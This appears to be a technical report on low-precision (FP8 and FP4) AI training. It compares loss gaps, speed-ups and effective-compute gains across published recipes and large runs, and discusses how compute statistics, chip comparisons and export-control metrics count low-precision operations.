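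A developer can also try to prevent the gap with a recipe such as Mosaic NVFP4, which Agrusa and colleagues built from several published techniques. It applies Hadamard rotations to both backward multiplications and uses Quartet II's MS-EDEN rounding for the gradients. For the other tensors it uses Four Over Six, which chooses between two scale factors for each block. It keeps the last 15 per cent of the network in BF16.

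A test of this recipe used the same 8-billion-parameter hybrid design that NVIDIA had used, again for 1 trillion tokens. The final gap to BF16 was just under 1.2 per cent, 0.24 points smaller than with NVIDIA's recipe. NVIDIA's recipe therefore had a gap of about 1.4 per cent in this test, close to the 1.5 per cent NVIDIA first reported. For a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, Mosaic reduced the gap by 0.36 points, to just under 0.81 per cent.

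If closing a given gap takes the same number of extra tokens as before, gaps of 1.2 and 0.81 per cent would multiply effective compute by 1.10 and 1.24 relative to BF16. A developer who already trains in FP8 would lose effective compute, with multipliers of 0.83 and 0.94, if FP8 has no gap of its own. These figures also assume that Mosaic runs as fast as NVIDIA's recipe, although Mosaic does more work to prepare the numbers.

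On the mixture-of-experts model, Mosaic had a lasting lead over NVIDIA's recipe only after the first 75 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues attribute the misleading early rankings partly to training noise and the random choices in the Hadamard rotations. They trust short tests only to catch serious instability.

This makes it harder to judge the improvement reported in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), whose main comparison lasted 60 billion tokens. The paper found that outliers, the largest values, jump from channel to channel early in training but later settle in a few fixed "hot channels".

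The method finds the channels with the largest rounding errors and feeds those errors back into the multiplication as extra columns, which cancels most of the error. It also keeps some attention layers in BF16 because they are especially sensitive to rounding. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, which needs less compute than ordinary attention, the method cut the gap to BF16 from 0.94 to 0.59 per cent.

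The last four layers also stayed in BF16. Putting them in NVFP4 instead raised the gap to 0.91 per cent, undoing nearly all of the improvement.

Dong and colleagues' recipe improves quality, but it took 8.6 per cent longer than plain NVFP4 on this 1.3-billion-parameter model and 12.9 per cent longer on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At 36 per cent more tokens per point, cutting the gap by 0.35 points is equivalent to training on about 11 per cent more tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter model would therefore gain slightly overall, and the Qwen3 model would lose slightly if its gap shrank by the same amount.

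### Speed and loss for the same recipes

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026), a single-author manuscript, reports both speed and loss for each recipe. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-type model on 160 billion tokens and measured speed in short, separate tests on GB200 chips.

With NVFP4 in every block, training with NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library was 1.47 times as fast as BF16 and ended with a loss gap of 1.34 per cent. Training with Hu's own MXFP4 code, which merges number conversion with the surrounding operations, was 1.98 times as fast as BF16 and ended with a gap of 2.11 per cent. The table also gives the gap on a separate set of validation text and estimates the net gain from each gap, again assuming 36 per cent more tokens for each percentage point of gap.

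| Recipe | Speed ratio | Training gap | Validation gap | Net gain, by training gap | Net gain, by validation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 in every block | 1.47 | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 0.30% | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.11% | −0.30% | 1.03 | 2.17 |
| MXFP4 without Hadamard transform | 2.01 | 6.53% | 6.70% | 0.27 | 0.26 |

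Keeping four of the 32 blocks in BF16 reduced speed by only 2 per cent and removed about a third of the training gap, a much better trade-off than Dong and colleagues' corrections. The Hadamard transform reduced MXFP4's speed by less than 2 per cent and cut its training gap by two-thirds.

A Hadamard transform widened the training gap of one of Hu's NVFP4 variants from 2.24 to 2.88 per cent. Rounding error in a single operation was also a poor guide to final loss. This NVFP4 variant was more accurate than MXFP4 in all 288 of Hu's comparisons of one backward multiplication. Yet models that used it for that multiplication ended with a loss nearly 2 per cent higher than the all-MXFP4 model with a 32-value Hadamard transform.

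The MXFP4 result with the Hadamard transform is surprising and hard to interpret, and it needs to be repeated. It barely improves on BF16 when measured by training loss, but more than doubles effective compute when measured by validation loss. Hu trained each recipe only once and calculated the training-loss gaps from a single batch near the end. The BF16 run was also an older one. Hu shifted its curve in the plots to correct for differences from later runs, but calculated the gaps from the uncorrected losses.

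Some of the 1.98 speed ratio may also be unrelated to the lower precision. The MXFP4 run processed four sequences at a time on each GPU, while the BF16 run processed two and recomputed more of its intermediate results to save memory. Merging operations could speed up BF16 training as well.

The estimate of how many extra tokens it takes to close a quality gap is also weak. Hu's model was trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, while the run behind the estimate used 125. At 20, a model still improves quickly with more text, so closing a gap should take a smaller percentage of extra tokens. But Hu also kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up. If the gaps had widened as they did in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, the net gains would be lower.

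### Whether to trust loss or benchmark scores

By benchmark scores, NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model looks as good as its FP8 twin:

| Benchmarks | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| General knowledge, average | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |
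| Common sense, average | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The NVFP4 model scored lower on eight of the 14 individual tests, higher on five and the same on one, and the average difference was very close to zero. If these scores measured quality precisely, the whole speed-up would count as a gain, 1.20 over FP8 rather than 0.76.

But benchmark scores are much noisier than loss. In Agrusa and colleagues' repeated runs, models trained with the same recipe differed by at most about 0.06 per cent in loss, but by 0.7 to 9.8 per cent in benchmark scores, with MMLU-Pro varying the most. Code scores varied by about 6 or 7 per cent, more than the 4.8 per cent drop in the table, so that drop could be noise. NVIDIA also suspects this, because one of the two code scores fell at the last checkpoint. The NVFP4 model's higher scores in other subjects could be noise too.

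These scores are too noisy to rank the recipes. Mosaic had a lower loss than NVIDIA's recipe on both models, but it scored lower on MMLU-Pro with the 8-billion-parameter model, at 27.6 compared with 29.7.

Equal benchmark scores also don't show that two models have the same effective compute. If NVFP4 needs 1.59 times as many tokens to match FP8, an NVFP4 model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be equivalent to an FP8 model trained on 6.3 trillion. That FP8 model would probably score only slightly lower on most benchmarks than one trained on the full 10 trillion, and noise could easily hide the difference. A developer who judged quality by these benchmarks alone could lose more than a third of the effective compute without noticing.

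In Dong and colleagues' tests of a 340-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, the BF16 version averaged 39.5 on benchmarks and the plain NVFP4 version averaged 53.2. Rounding can't plausibly improve a model that much, so something probably went wrong with the BF16 run. This weakens the paper's claim that its recipe matches BF16 on benchmarks.

Measured loss may depend on the precision used to evaluate the model. During FP4 training, the forward pass rounds numbers to FP4, so the training loss includes the effect of that rounding. NVIDIA ran the 12-billion-parameter model's benchmarks in BF16, without FP4 rounding. If the validation loss came from the NVFP4 forward pass, some of the 1.5 per cent gap may disappear when the finished model runs in BF16.

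NVIDIA's late-switching results fit this explanation, since restoring BF16 for less than 1 per cent of training closed much of the gap. Hu's NVFP4 models were also less far behind BF16 on validation text than in training, which fits if Hu ran validation in BF16, as with the benchmarks. But the explanation can't account for all of Hu's results. The MXFP4 model without the Hadamard transform was just as far behind on validation text as in training, and removing the rounding doesn't explain how the version with the transform could beat BF16.

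Loss on held-out text is a better measure than benchmarks for estimating effective compute, because it can detect differences that benchmarks miss. The comparison should use the precision in which the developer will serve the model. The measured loss should include the effect of FP4 rounding during evaluation if the model will run in FP4, but not if it will run in BF16, because the rounding then stops when training ends.

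## Which precision frontier developers say they use

Few developers train a second, higher-precision copy of a full-scale model for comparison, but many more state which number format they used. These statements show how widely developers have adopted FP8 and FP4, and some include a speed or loss figure from a very large run.

### Epoch AI's survey

The broadest count is *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It identified the training format of 272 of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. BF16 and FP16, an older 16-bit format, were each used in half of models around their third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same path, it could be standard by about 2028. Epoch AI says 4-bit training may come next, but that its stability remains a challenge.

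A script searched each model's technical report and code for terms such as "fp16" and "dtype". It passed the surrounding text to GPT-4.1, which assigned a format. Epoch AI compared the results with 194 entries labelled by hand and found 8 errors. A larger set of more than 1,500 models, 570 of them with a known format, showed very similar trends.

Missing models are a bigger problem for the survey than wrong labels. Epoch AI couldn't determine the format of many recent high-profile models because their developers publish fewer technical details. It also found that early adopters of a new format tend to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. The survey therefore lacks many of the models most likely to have switched to FP8 first, and probably dates the switch at the frontier too late.

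The survey also counts each model once, however much compute its training used, so FP8 could account for most of the world's training compute while only a minority of models used it.

In September 2025, four months after the survey, NVIDIA described FP8 training as already widely adopted in its paper on NVFP4 pretraining. "Widely" is vague, and NVIDIA sells the chips that make FP8 worthwhile. But its claim is compatible with the survey if the largest developers switched to FP8 first.

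### Disclosed training runs

The table below draws on five reports by developers, which give more detail than a survey label. The earliest is the DeepSeek-V3 report. The others are *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), from the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, a Chinese developer of open models; NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026); and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All the models are mixtures of experts, so the table gives both total parameters and the number active for each token.

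| Report | Model (total / active parameters) | Tokens | Pretraining format | Kept in higher precision | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (671B / 37B) | 14.8T | FP8 | Embeddings, output layer, expert routing, normalisation, attention products | Loss within 0.25% of BF16 in smaller models |
| Oct 2025 | Ling-1T (1T / 51B) | 20T | FP8 | A minority of linear layers, among other parts | 15% better utilisation than BF16; loss within 0.25% over 900B tokens |
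| 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B / 3B) | 25T | BF16 | – | – |
| Apr 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super (120B / 12B) | 25T | NVFP4 | Last 15% of the network, attention projections, embeddings and some others | Late switch to MXFP8 improved loss but not benchmark scores |
| Jun 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (550B / 55B) | 20T | NVFP4 | Nearly the same as Super | Loss gap to BF16 branches below 0.4% on average |
| Jun 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6T / 49B) | 33T | FP8, by implication | – | FP4 used only after pretraining |

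These developers all release their models' weights, so the table is a poor guide to closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Models described as trained in FP8 or NVFP4 use that format for only part of the network. The Ling Team describes its models as trained "entirely in FP8 precision", but in its detailed account it applies FP8 to "most linear layers". Nemotron 3 Super keeps several kinds of layer in BF16 throughout the network, as well as everything in the last 15 per cent. It also uses MXFP8 instead of NVFP4 for one projection in each Mamba layer, because NVFP4 rounded too many of the projection's values to zero in smaller models.

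### Ling-1T's gain from FP8

Ling-1T provides the most useful FP8 figures, because its developers measured both speed and loss on the trillion-parameter model itself. They trained it on 2,016 Hopper GPUs, and FP8 raised utilisation, the share of a chip's peak rate that training achieves, by about 15 per cent over BF16. This is almost certainly a relative gain, with utilisation for both formats calculated against the same peak rate. If each format were measured against its own peak, a 15 per cent gain would mean that FP8 trained 2.3 times as fast as BF16, which is more than Hopper allows because its FP8 peak is only twice its BF16 peak.

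A speed ratio of 1.15 is near the low end of the FP8 measurements from smaller models. By Amdahl's law, the accelerated multiplications took only about a quarter of the BF16 step time.

The loss gap averaged about 0.1 per cent. At a loss of 2, that gap and a speed ratio of 1.15 give a net gain of 1.08 to 1.10, depending on which of the two sets of Chinchilla constants is used. If the final gap were 0.25 per cent, the net gain would be between 0.99 and 1.04. The comparison covered less than a twentieth of the 20-trillion-token run. It also didn't cover a period of falling learning rate, which is when NVIDIA's FP4 gap widened, because the Ling Team averages saved copies of the model instead of lowering the rate.

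Other engineering increased Ling-1T's training speed far more than FP8 did. Better scheduling, faster communication, merged GPU programs and more efficient recomputation raised the FP8 run's utilisation from 16.9 to 31.4 per cent, making it 1.86 times as fast.

### Nemotron 3 and pretraining in FP4

NVIDIA trained the smallest Nemotron 3 model in BF16 and the two larger ones in NVFP4. Training Ultra, the largest, took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, counting only active parameters. That is nine times as many as in the 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 run that NVIDIA compared with FP8.

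Ultra has no full BF16 twin. Instead, NVIDIA copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. Each copy serves as a stand-in for a model trained in higher precision:

| Branch point | Gap over the first 5B tokens | Gap over the last 5B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5T tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10T tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16T tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

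The 0.03 per cent figure is misleading because training had begun to diverge by then in both the NVFP4 run and the BF16 copy, and their losses moved closer together as it did. Switching to BF16 didn't stop the divergence, so rounding probably wasn't the only cause, though the BF16 copy had started from weights trained in NVFP4 for 16 trillion tokens.

The first two branches suggest a much smaller penalty than the 1.5 per cent gap of the 12-billion-parameter model. At the earlier estimate of 36 per cent more tokens per percentage point, closing a gap of 0.34 per cent takes 11 per cent more tokens. With NVIDIA's measured speed ratios, the net gain would be a factor of 1.43 over BF16 and 1.08 over an FP8 run with no loss in quality.

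Those gains are probably overstated. Both gaps were still growing when the branches ended, and each branch had to repair the model with less than 2 per cent of the number of tokens already used in NVFP4 training. Both branches also came before the learning rate fell. The speed ratios come from a different, much smaller model.

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA tested whether a late switch to higher precision would help, as it had for the 12-billion-parameter model. It switched everything to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens and continued to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no benchmark showed a lasting gain, so NVIDIA completed the main run in NVFP4. The test doesn't rule out a useful gain in effective compute, because benchmarks are noisy and the test ended only 0.6 trillion tokens into the 5-trillion-token learning-rate decay.

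*Nemotron 3 Super* also reports that 7 per cent of the model's weight gradients were exactly zero by the end of pretraining. In a test on the Nano design, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, and the count returned to normal when the engineers switched back to BF16. They found that some channels in the expert layers were fading towards zero, and they think NVFP4 speeds this up by rounding small gradients to zero. If the faded channels contribute little, NVFP4 reduces the model's effective parameter count, and the reduction grows as training continues.

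### Training in FP4 and releasing weights in FP4

The format of a released model doesn't show which precision its developer used to train it. NVIDIA pretrained Ultra in NVFP4 but released the base model in BF16, which is possible because FP4 training keeps a master copy of the weights in higher precision. It released the finished model in both BF16 and NVFP4, using a separate compression step to make the NVFP4 version. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) lists the same kinds of release. NVIDIA also ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with MXFP4 weights in speed tests, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI pretrained it in FP4.

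DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its expert weights in FP4. DeepSeek introduced the format only in post-training, when it trained the model with rounded expert weights so that the model could adapt to them. The *DeepSeek-V4* paper refers to an existing FP8 training framework, which implies that pretraining used FP8.

On current chips, these FP4 weights take up less memory and are faster to read, but they don't speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek multiplies them by FP8 activations, and existing hardware has the same peak rate for FP4 × FP8 as for FP8 × FP8. Future chips could in theory make the mixed operation a third more efficient.

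### What a developer's choice reveals

A developer who chooses FP8 for a very large run presumably expects a net gain factor above 1 after the cost of the extra engineering, but the choice doesn't show how large a gain the developer expects. The Ling Team adopted FP8 for a speed-up of about 15 per cent, so even universal adoption wouldn't show that developers get most of FP8's doubled peak rate.

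Developers can also choose low precision for reasons other than effective compute, such as saving memory. NVIDIA has another reason to train in NVFP4, because a successful model advertises its chips. Its disclosures are good evidence that FP4 training can work at this scale, but its choice of NVFP4 is weaker evidence of the size of the gain than the same choice by a developer that buys NVIDIA's chips.

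Developers may also choose FP8 over FP4 because of their hardware rather than a judgement about quality. Ling-1T was trained on Hopper GPUs, which have no FP4 arithmetic, so FP4 pretraining would have lowered the model's quality without speeding up the multiplications. Published runs are a selected sample, because developers have little reason to report low-precision runs they abandon.

### Reinforcement learning

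After pretraining, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the answers takes much of the compute, so generation speed matters as well as training speed.

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and when it is generating only a few answers at once, the chip may spend more time reading weights from memory than multiplying them. *Nemotron 3 Super* notes this for mixture-of-experts models when fast responses are the priority. Four-bit weights take about half as long to read as 8-bit ones, so they can speed up generation even on a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit. DeepSeek-V4 generates its answers with FP4 weights during reinforcement learning.

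For example, if generation takes 70 per cent of the RL stage's time, Amdahl's law implies that doubling generation speed would make the stage 1.54 times as fast without changing the training steps.

Dong and colleagues tested low precision in both training and generation, using eight Blackwell GPUs to train Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best-known result, which used NVFP4 for training and FP8 for generation, came within 2 per cent of a run done entirely in BF16. Both runs reached an average reward of about 0.95. If the reward is the share of correct answers, a 2 per cent drop from 0.95 would raise the failure rate from 5 to about 7 per cent.

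When Dong and colleagues also used NVFP4 for generation, the reward stopped improving. This result is compatible with DeepSeek's use of FP4 weights because DeepSeek rounds mainly the expert weights to FP4, keeps the activations in FP8, and has trained the model to work with that rounding.

The 2 per cent result covers only one 8-billion-parameter model on an easy benchmark, and Dong and colleagues say they focused on numerical behaviour, not on the speed of a full training system. The NVFP4 runs produced answers of about 400 tokens, compared with 500 for BF16. Shorter answers would take less compute to generate, but one small experiment can't show that NVFP4 reliably shortens them.

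### Why pretraining penalties may not carry over to RL

Rounding in pretraining affects only what the model learns from a fixed set of text, but in RL it also changes the training data, because the model generates that data itself. If generation and training use different formats, the two versions of the model assign different probabilities to the same answer, while standard RL methods assume that these probabilities match.

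Dong and colleagues partly corrected for this by weighting each token or whole answer by

min(p_train/p_gen, 2)

where p_train is its probability under the model being trained and p_gen is its probability under the version that wrote it. The cap of 2 stops a few unlikely answers from dominating an update. The correction can have side effects. When they applied it to individual tokens, the model's choices became much more random after about 60 steps.

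RL also makes smaller changes to the weights. Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^−6 for RL, compared with a peak of 3 × 10^−4 in pretraining. Updates this small may leave many FP4 weights unchanged, so the FP4 model that generates the answers may lag behind the high-precision master copy.

However, a higher loss doesn't always mean more wrong answers. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12.67 billion tokens of worked mathematics, the NVFP4 model's loss exceeded the BF16 model's by a growing margin. Yet its average score over three runs was higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (0.624 compared with 0.605) and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (0.465 compared with 0.477). These tests grade only the final answer, so many small errors in the probabilities of individual words don't affect the score.

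Errors from low precision may do more harm in long answers, because each token depends on the ones before it and an early mistake can make the rest wrong. The GSM8K experiment capped answers at 1,024 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V4 supports contexts of a million tokens.

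## How trend data count low-precision operations

When developers move to FP8 or FP4, compute figures for new chips and training runs become harder to compare with older ones, because growth in the figures may come from more and better hardware or only from a change of number format.

People often confuse trends in chips' peak operations per second with trends in training runs' total operations. Low precision can inflate both, but by different amounts.

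### Two overstatements

Suppose a series on chip performance quotes each generation at the lowest precision it supports. When a new generation adds FP8, the quoted rate goes up by the ratio of the FP8 peak to the BF16 peak, on top of any real improvement in the hardware. A developer who switches to FP8 gets only the net gain, so the series overstates the value of the new format by

peak ratio / (s × eff_N × eff_D)

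A count of a run's operations, such as 6ND, already allows for the real training speed. If FP8 makes training s times as fast, the cluster gets through s times as many operations in the same time, and the count rises by exactly s. The count leaves out only the loss of quality, so it overstates effective compute by

1/(eff_N × eff_D)

Both formulas rely on the multiplication rule. If low precision adds a loss floor, or the developer can't change the model's size, the formulas should use the fraction of compute the run actually retains instead of eff_N × eff_D.

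The table shows an example in which 10,000 Blackwell GPUs train for 80 days at the speeds NVIDIA measured: 1,165 teraFLOPS per GPU in BF16, 1,540 in FP8 and 1,850 in FP4. It assumes that 0.90 of the FP8 compute remains after the loss in model quality, which matches a loss gap of about 0.25 per cent. For FP4, it uses 0.63, the rough estimate for a gap of 1.5 per cent, and 0.90, the estimate from the Nemotron 3 Ultra branches. All ratios are relative to BF16.

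| Format | Peak ratio | Operations in 80 days | eff_N × eff_D | Net gain | Overstatement by peak rate | Overstatement by operation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| FP8 | 2 | 1.06 × 10^26 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.7 | 1.11 |
| FP4, larger loss of quality | 4 | 1.28 × 10^26 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.59 |
| FP4, smaller loss of quality | 4 | 1.28 × 10^26 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 2.8 | 1.11 |

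In the third row, the peak rate quadruples and the run contains 59 per cent more operations, but the model is no better than the one the cluster would have trained in BF16. Even with the smaller loss of quality, the peak rate overstates the gain by a factor of nearly three, while the operation count overstates it by only 11 per cent.

Most of the error in the peak-rate series therefore comes from counting speed that training never reaches. Operation counts are much more reliable for comparing runs, unless the training recipe greatly reduces model quality.

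Each overstatement happens once, when the format changes, so the operation counts of two FP8 runs with similar recipes can be compared without correction.

### Chip comparisons across formats

In November 2025, Google advertised Ironwood, its seventh-generation AI chip, as having ten times the peak performance of the TPU v5p, a chip from 2023. The claim compares Ironwood's 4,614 teraFLOPS in FP8 with the v5p's 459 teraFLOPS in BF16, so part of the tenfold gain comes from the change of format.

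Ironwood's BF16 peak is 2,307 teraFLOPS, 5.0 times the v5p's. The ratio is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, where the v5p can perform 918 trillion integer operations per second. Comparing Ironwood's 8-bit peak with the v5p's BF16 peak gives a tenfold increase. Over the roughly two years between the chips, a tenfold increase is growth of 3.2 times a year, and a fivefold increase is growth of 2.2 times a year.

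A developer moving from BF16 on the v5p to FP8 on Ironwood would still gain something from the format. If the net gain from FP8 were a factor of 1.19, as in the table, effective training performance would rise about sixfold, and the advertised figure would be too high by a factor of 1.7. That net gain comes from measurements on NVIDIA chips, though, and may differ on Google's.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) rejects, for two reasons, the option of counting each of the 500 systems in its dataset at the highest rate it could reach in any 32-, 16- or 8-bit format. This method would make systems from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, because their chips supported 8-bit arithmetic before many developers trained with it. A forecast based on this method would also assume that developers will keep moving to shorter formats.

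They also write that they are unsure when 8-bit training first became widespread, because developers usually don't report the precision they used. Without that date, nobody can say in which year a series should start counting 8-bit operations.

Pilz and colleagues therefore used 16-bit performance, which they had for 92 per cent of the systems. They found that the 16-bit performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from 2019 to 2025. They acknowledge that this measure leaves out what companies gained from lower precision. A fixed 16-bit series understates growth by the net gain, which is a factor of 1.19 for FP8 in the example above.

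Counting 8-bit rather than 16-bit operations made little difference to the growth rates. A likely reason is that the ratio between the two changed only once. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, already performed 8-bit integer operations at twice its 16-bit rate, and the H100 kept the same ratio. Once most systems used these chips, the 8-bit series was twice as high as the 16-bit one but grew equally fast.

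The effect is larger for a single generation of chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a general growth trend for AI chips of 1.38 times a year in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.9 times over two years. If a new generation is quoted in a format with half as many bits as the last, the apparent improvement over those two years is 3.8 times, and about half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the change of format.

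### H100-equivalents

The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a common unit for large stocks of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's value in H100e as its on-paper 8-bit rate divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOPS in FP8. A GB200 GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOPS, counts as 0.66.

Because the format stays the same, newer chips get no extra credit for supporting shorter numbers. The GB200 would also be worth 2.53 H100s in BF16, since both chips double their rate in FP8. For some older chips, the ratio depends on the format. Google's TPU v4 peaks at 275 teraFLOPS in BF16 and is no faster in 8-bit arithmetic, so it counts as 0.14 H100e, although its BF16 peak is 0.28 times that of an H100.

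The H100e unit doesn't count FP4 gains either. A GB300 has a 50 per cent higher FP4 peak than a GB200 but almost the same FP8 peak, so both count as about 2.5 H100e. If their FP4 peaks were compared with the H100's FP8 peak, the GB200 would count as 5.1 and the GB300 as 7.6. The fixed 8-bit figure is the better guide for training, because much of the extra FP4 peak doesn't become effective compute.

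H100-equivalents measure chip capacity, not how well a developer used the chips or which number format it trained in. Operations per second also don't reflect other improvements that matter for running models, such as faster memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models as agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

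Mixing 16-bit and 8-bit rates can easily cause a twofold error. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading supercomputer will reach 2 × 10^22 operations per second in 2030, counted at 16-bit precision, which is equivalent to 20 million H100s. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rate instead would give 10 million.

### Weighting operations by bit length

The US export controls on AI chips correct for precision directly. Rules issued in October 2023 introduced a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

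TPP = peak rate (in trillions of operations per second) × bits per operation

A chip reaches the main total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 4,800 with 300 teraFLOPS in a 16-bit format or 600 in an 8-bit format. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 in either format, so Nvidia can't change it by quoting the other precision.

This works as long as halving the bits exactly doubles the peak rate. Blackwell has a TPP of 40,000 in BF16, FP8 and FP4. Blackwell Ultra has the same TPP in BF16 and FP8, but its FP4 peak of 15 petaFLOPS gives 60,000. Because the rule uses the highest value, Blackwell Ultra's TPP is 50 per cent higher than Blackwell's. By the earlier estimate from Amdahl's law, the higher FP4 peak would speed up FP4 training by only about 7 per cent, and it would not speed up BF16 or FP8 training.

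Weighting operations by bits would be a poor way to measure training runs, and TPP was never meant for that. In the cluster example, an FP8 run has 1.32 times as many operations as a BF16 run, but each would count half as much, so the weighted total would fall to 0.66 times the BF16 total. With FP4 it would fall to 0.40 times. Yet effective compute rises by 19 per cent with FP8 and either stays level or rises by 43 per cent with FP4.

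Lowering an operation's precision reduces the chip area it needs much more than it reduces its value for training. At an efficiency of 0.90, an FP8 operation is worth 0.90 of a BF16 operation. TPP and Kumar and colleagues' formula for training compute both count it as half, because they weight operations by bit width.

### Two ways to estimate a run's compute

Few developers publish the number of operations in a training run, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. If they know the model's size and the amount of data, they can use C ≈ 6ND, with N as the active parameters for a mixture of experts. Otherwise they can work from the hardware:

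C = number of chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when there is enough information, according to *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database. Estimating operations from the hardware usually requires a guess about utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50 per cent for large distributed runs.

Only the hardware method depends on the number format, because it uses the chip's peak rate, which varies by format. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI knew that training took about 2,500 V100-days but not which format OpenAI used. It assumed FP16 because a major company was training the model in 2020. At a peak of 125 teraFLOPS and 30 per cent utilisation, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, Epoch AI says the estimate could change by a factor of four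 depending on the precision and the use of the chip's matrix units, neither of which was reported.

Utilisation also depends on the number format, so an estimator who uses the right format can still get the operation count wrong. In NVIDIA's measurements, utilisation fell from 47 per cent in BF16 to 19 per cent in FP4. The table shows the estimated operation count divided by the true count for each format, if the estimator uses the BF16 utilisation for all of them.

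| Actual format | BF16 peak assumed | FP8 peak assumed | FP4 peak assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| FP8 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 3.03 |
| FP4 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 2.52 |

For an FP8 run, the BF16 peak rate gives a compute estimate 0.76 times the true value, which is closer than the 1.51 times given by the FP8 peak rate. Estimates that use the BF16 peak are off by at most a factor of 1.6, while those that use the FP4 peak are off by at least 2.5.

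Both methods can be tested on DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek published enough information about the training run. It pretrained the model in FP8 for 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which have a dense BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOPS. Counting from 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives 3.8 × 10^24 with the BF16 peak and 7.6 × 10^24 with the FP8 peak. The BF16 estimate is 15 per cent higher than the count from parameters and tokens, and the FP8 estimate is 2.3 times that count.

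*Training Compute Thresholds* advises using the peak rate of the format the developer used in each phase of training. That is correct only if utilisation is measured against the same peak. For a run that mixes formats, such as an NVFP4 run with some layers in BF16, no single peak is right, so measured tokens per second are a safer starting point.

### Epoch AI's model data and Grok 4

Epoch AI reports training compute as a raw count of operations. According to its documentation, it does not weight operations by number format, even though they may be more valuable in one format than in another, and it counts integer operations for older models that relied on them. Its database therefore overstates an FP8 run relative to a BF16 run by a factor of 1/(eff_N × eff_D). On the evidence so far, this factor is at most about 1.2 for good FP8 recipes at scale.

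The error from precision is small compared with the other uncertainties. Epoch AI's best confidence grade for a model, "Confident", allows an error of a factor of three in either direction, and "Speculative" allows a factor of about 31. But random errors tend to cancel across many models, whereas an error from precision pushes the trend in one direction as more developers switch to FP8.

To convert the training compute of models from companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai into dollars, Epoch AI assumes the BF16 peak rate unless the developers say they trained in FP8. If a developer used FP8 without saying so, the cost estimate is too high by a factor equal to the FP8 speed-up. If a developer did report FP8, doubling the peak rate without lowering the utilisation would halve the estimated cost, although most measured FP8 speed-ups would cut it by only 10 to 30 per cent.

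When too little information is available about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores, a method that doesn't require knowing the hardware or number format. It fits curves of benchmark score against training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate the new model's compute. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used this method for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

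Such a figure is closer to effective compute than to an operation count. If FP8 made a model slightly worse, its benchmark scores and its estimated compute would both fall, whereas 6ND would stay the same. Better data or a better architecture would raise the estimate too. The same list therefore contains two different quantities. (It also labels some estimates "High-precision" and others "Low-precision", but these labels describe Epoch AI's confidence and not the number format.)

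Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest known training run. Epoch AI lists the run at about 5 × 10^26 operations and estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI gives no number format with either figure, so readers can learn little from them about the precision xAI used.

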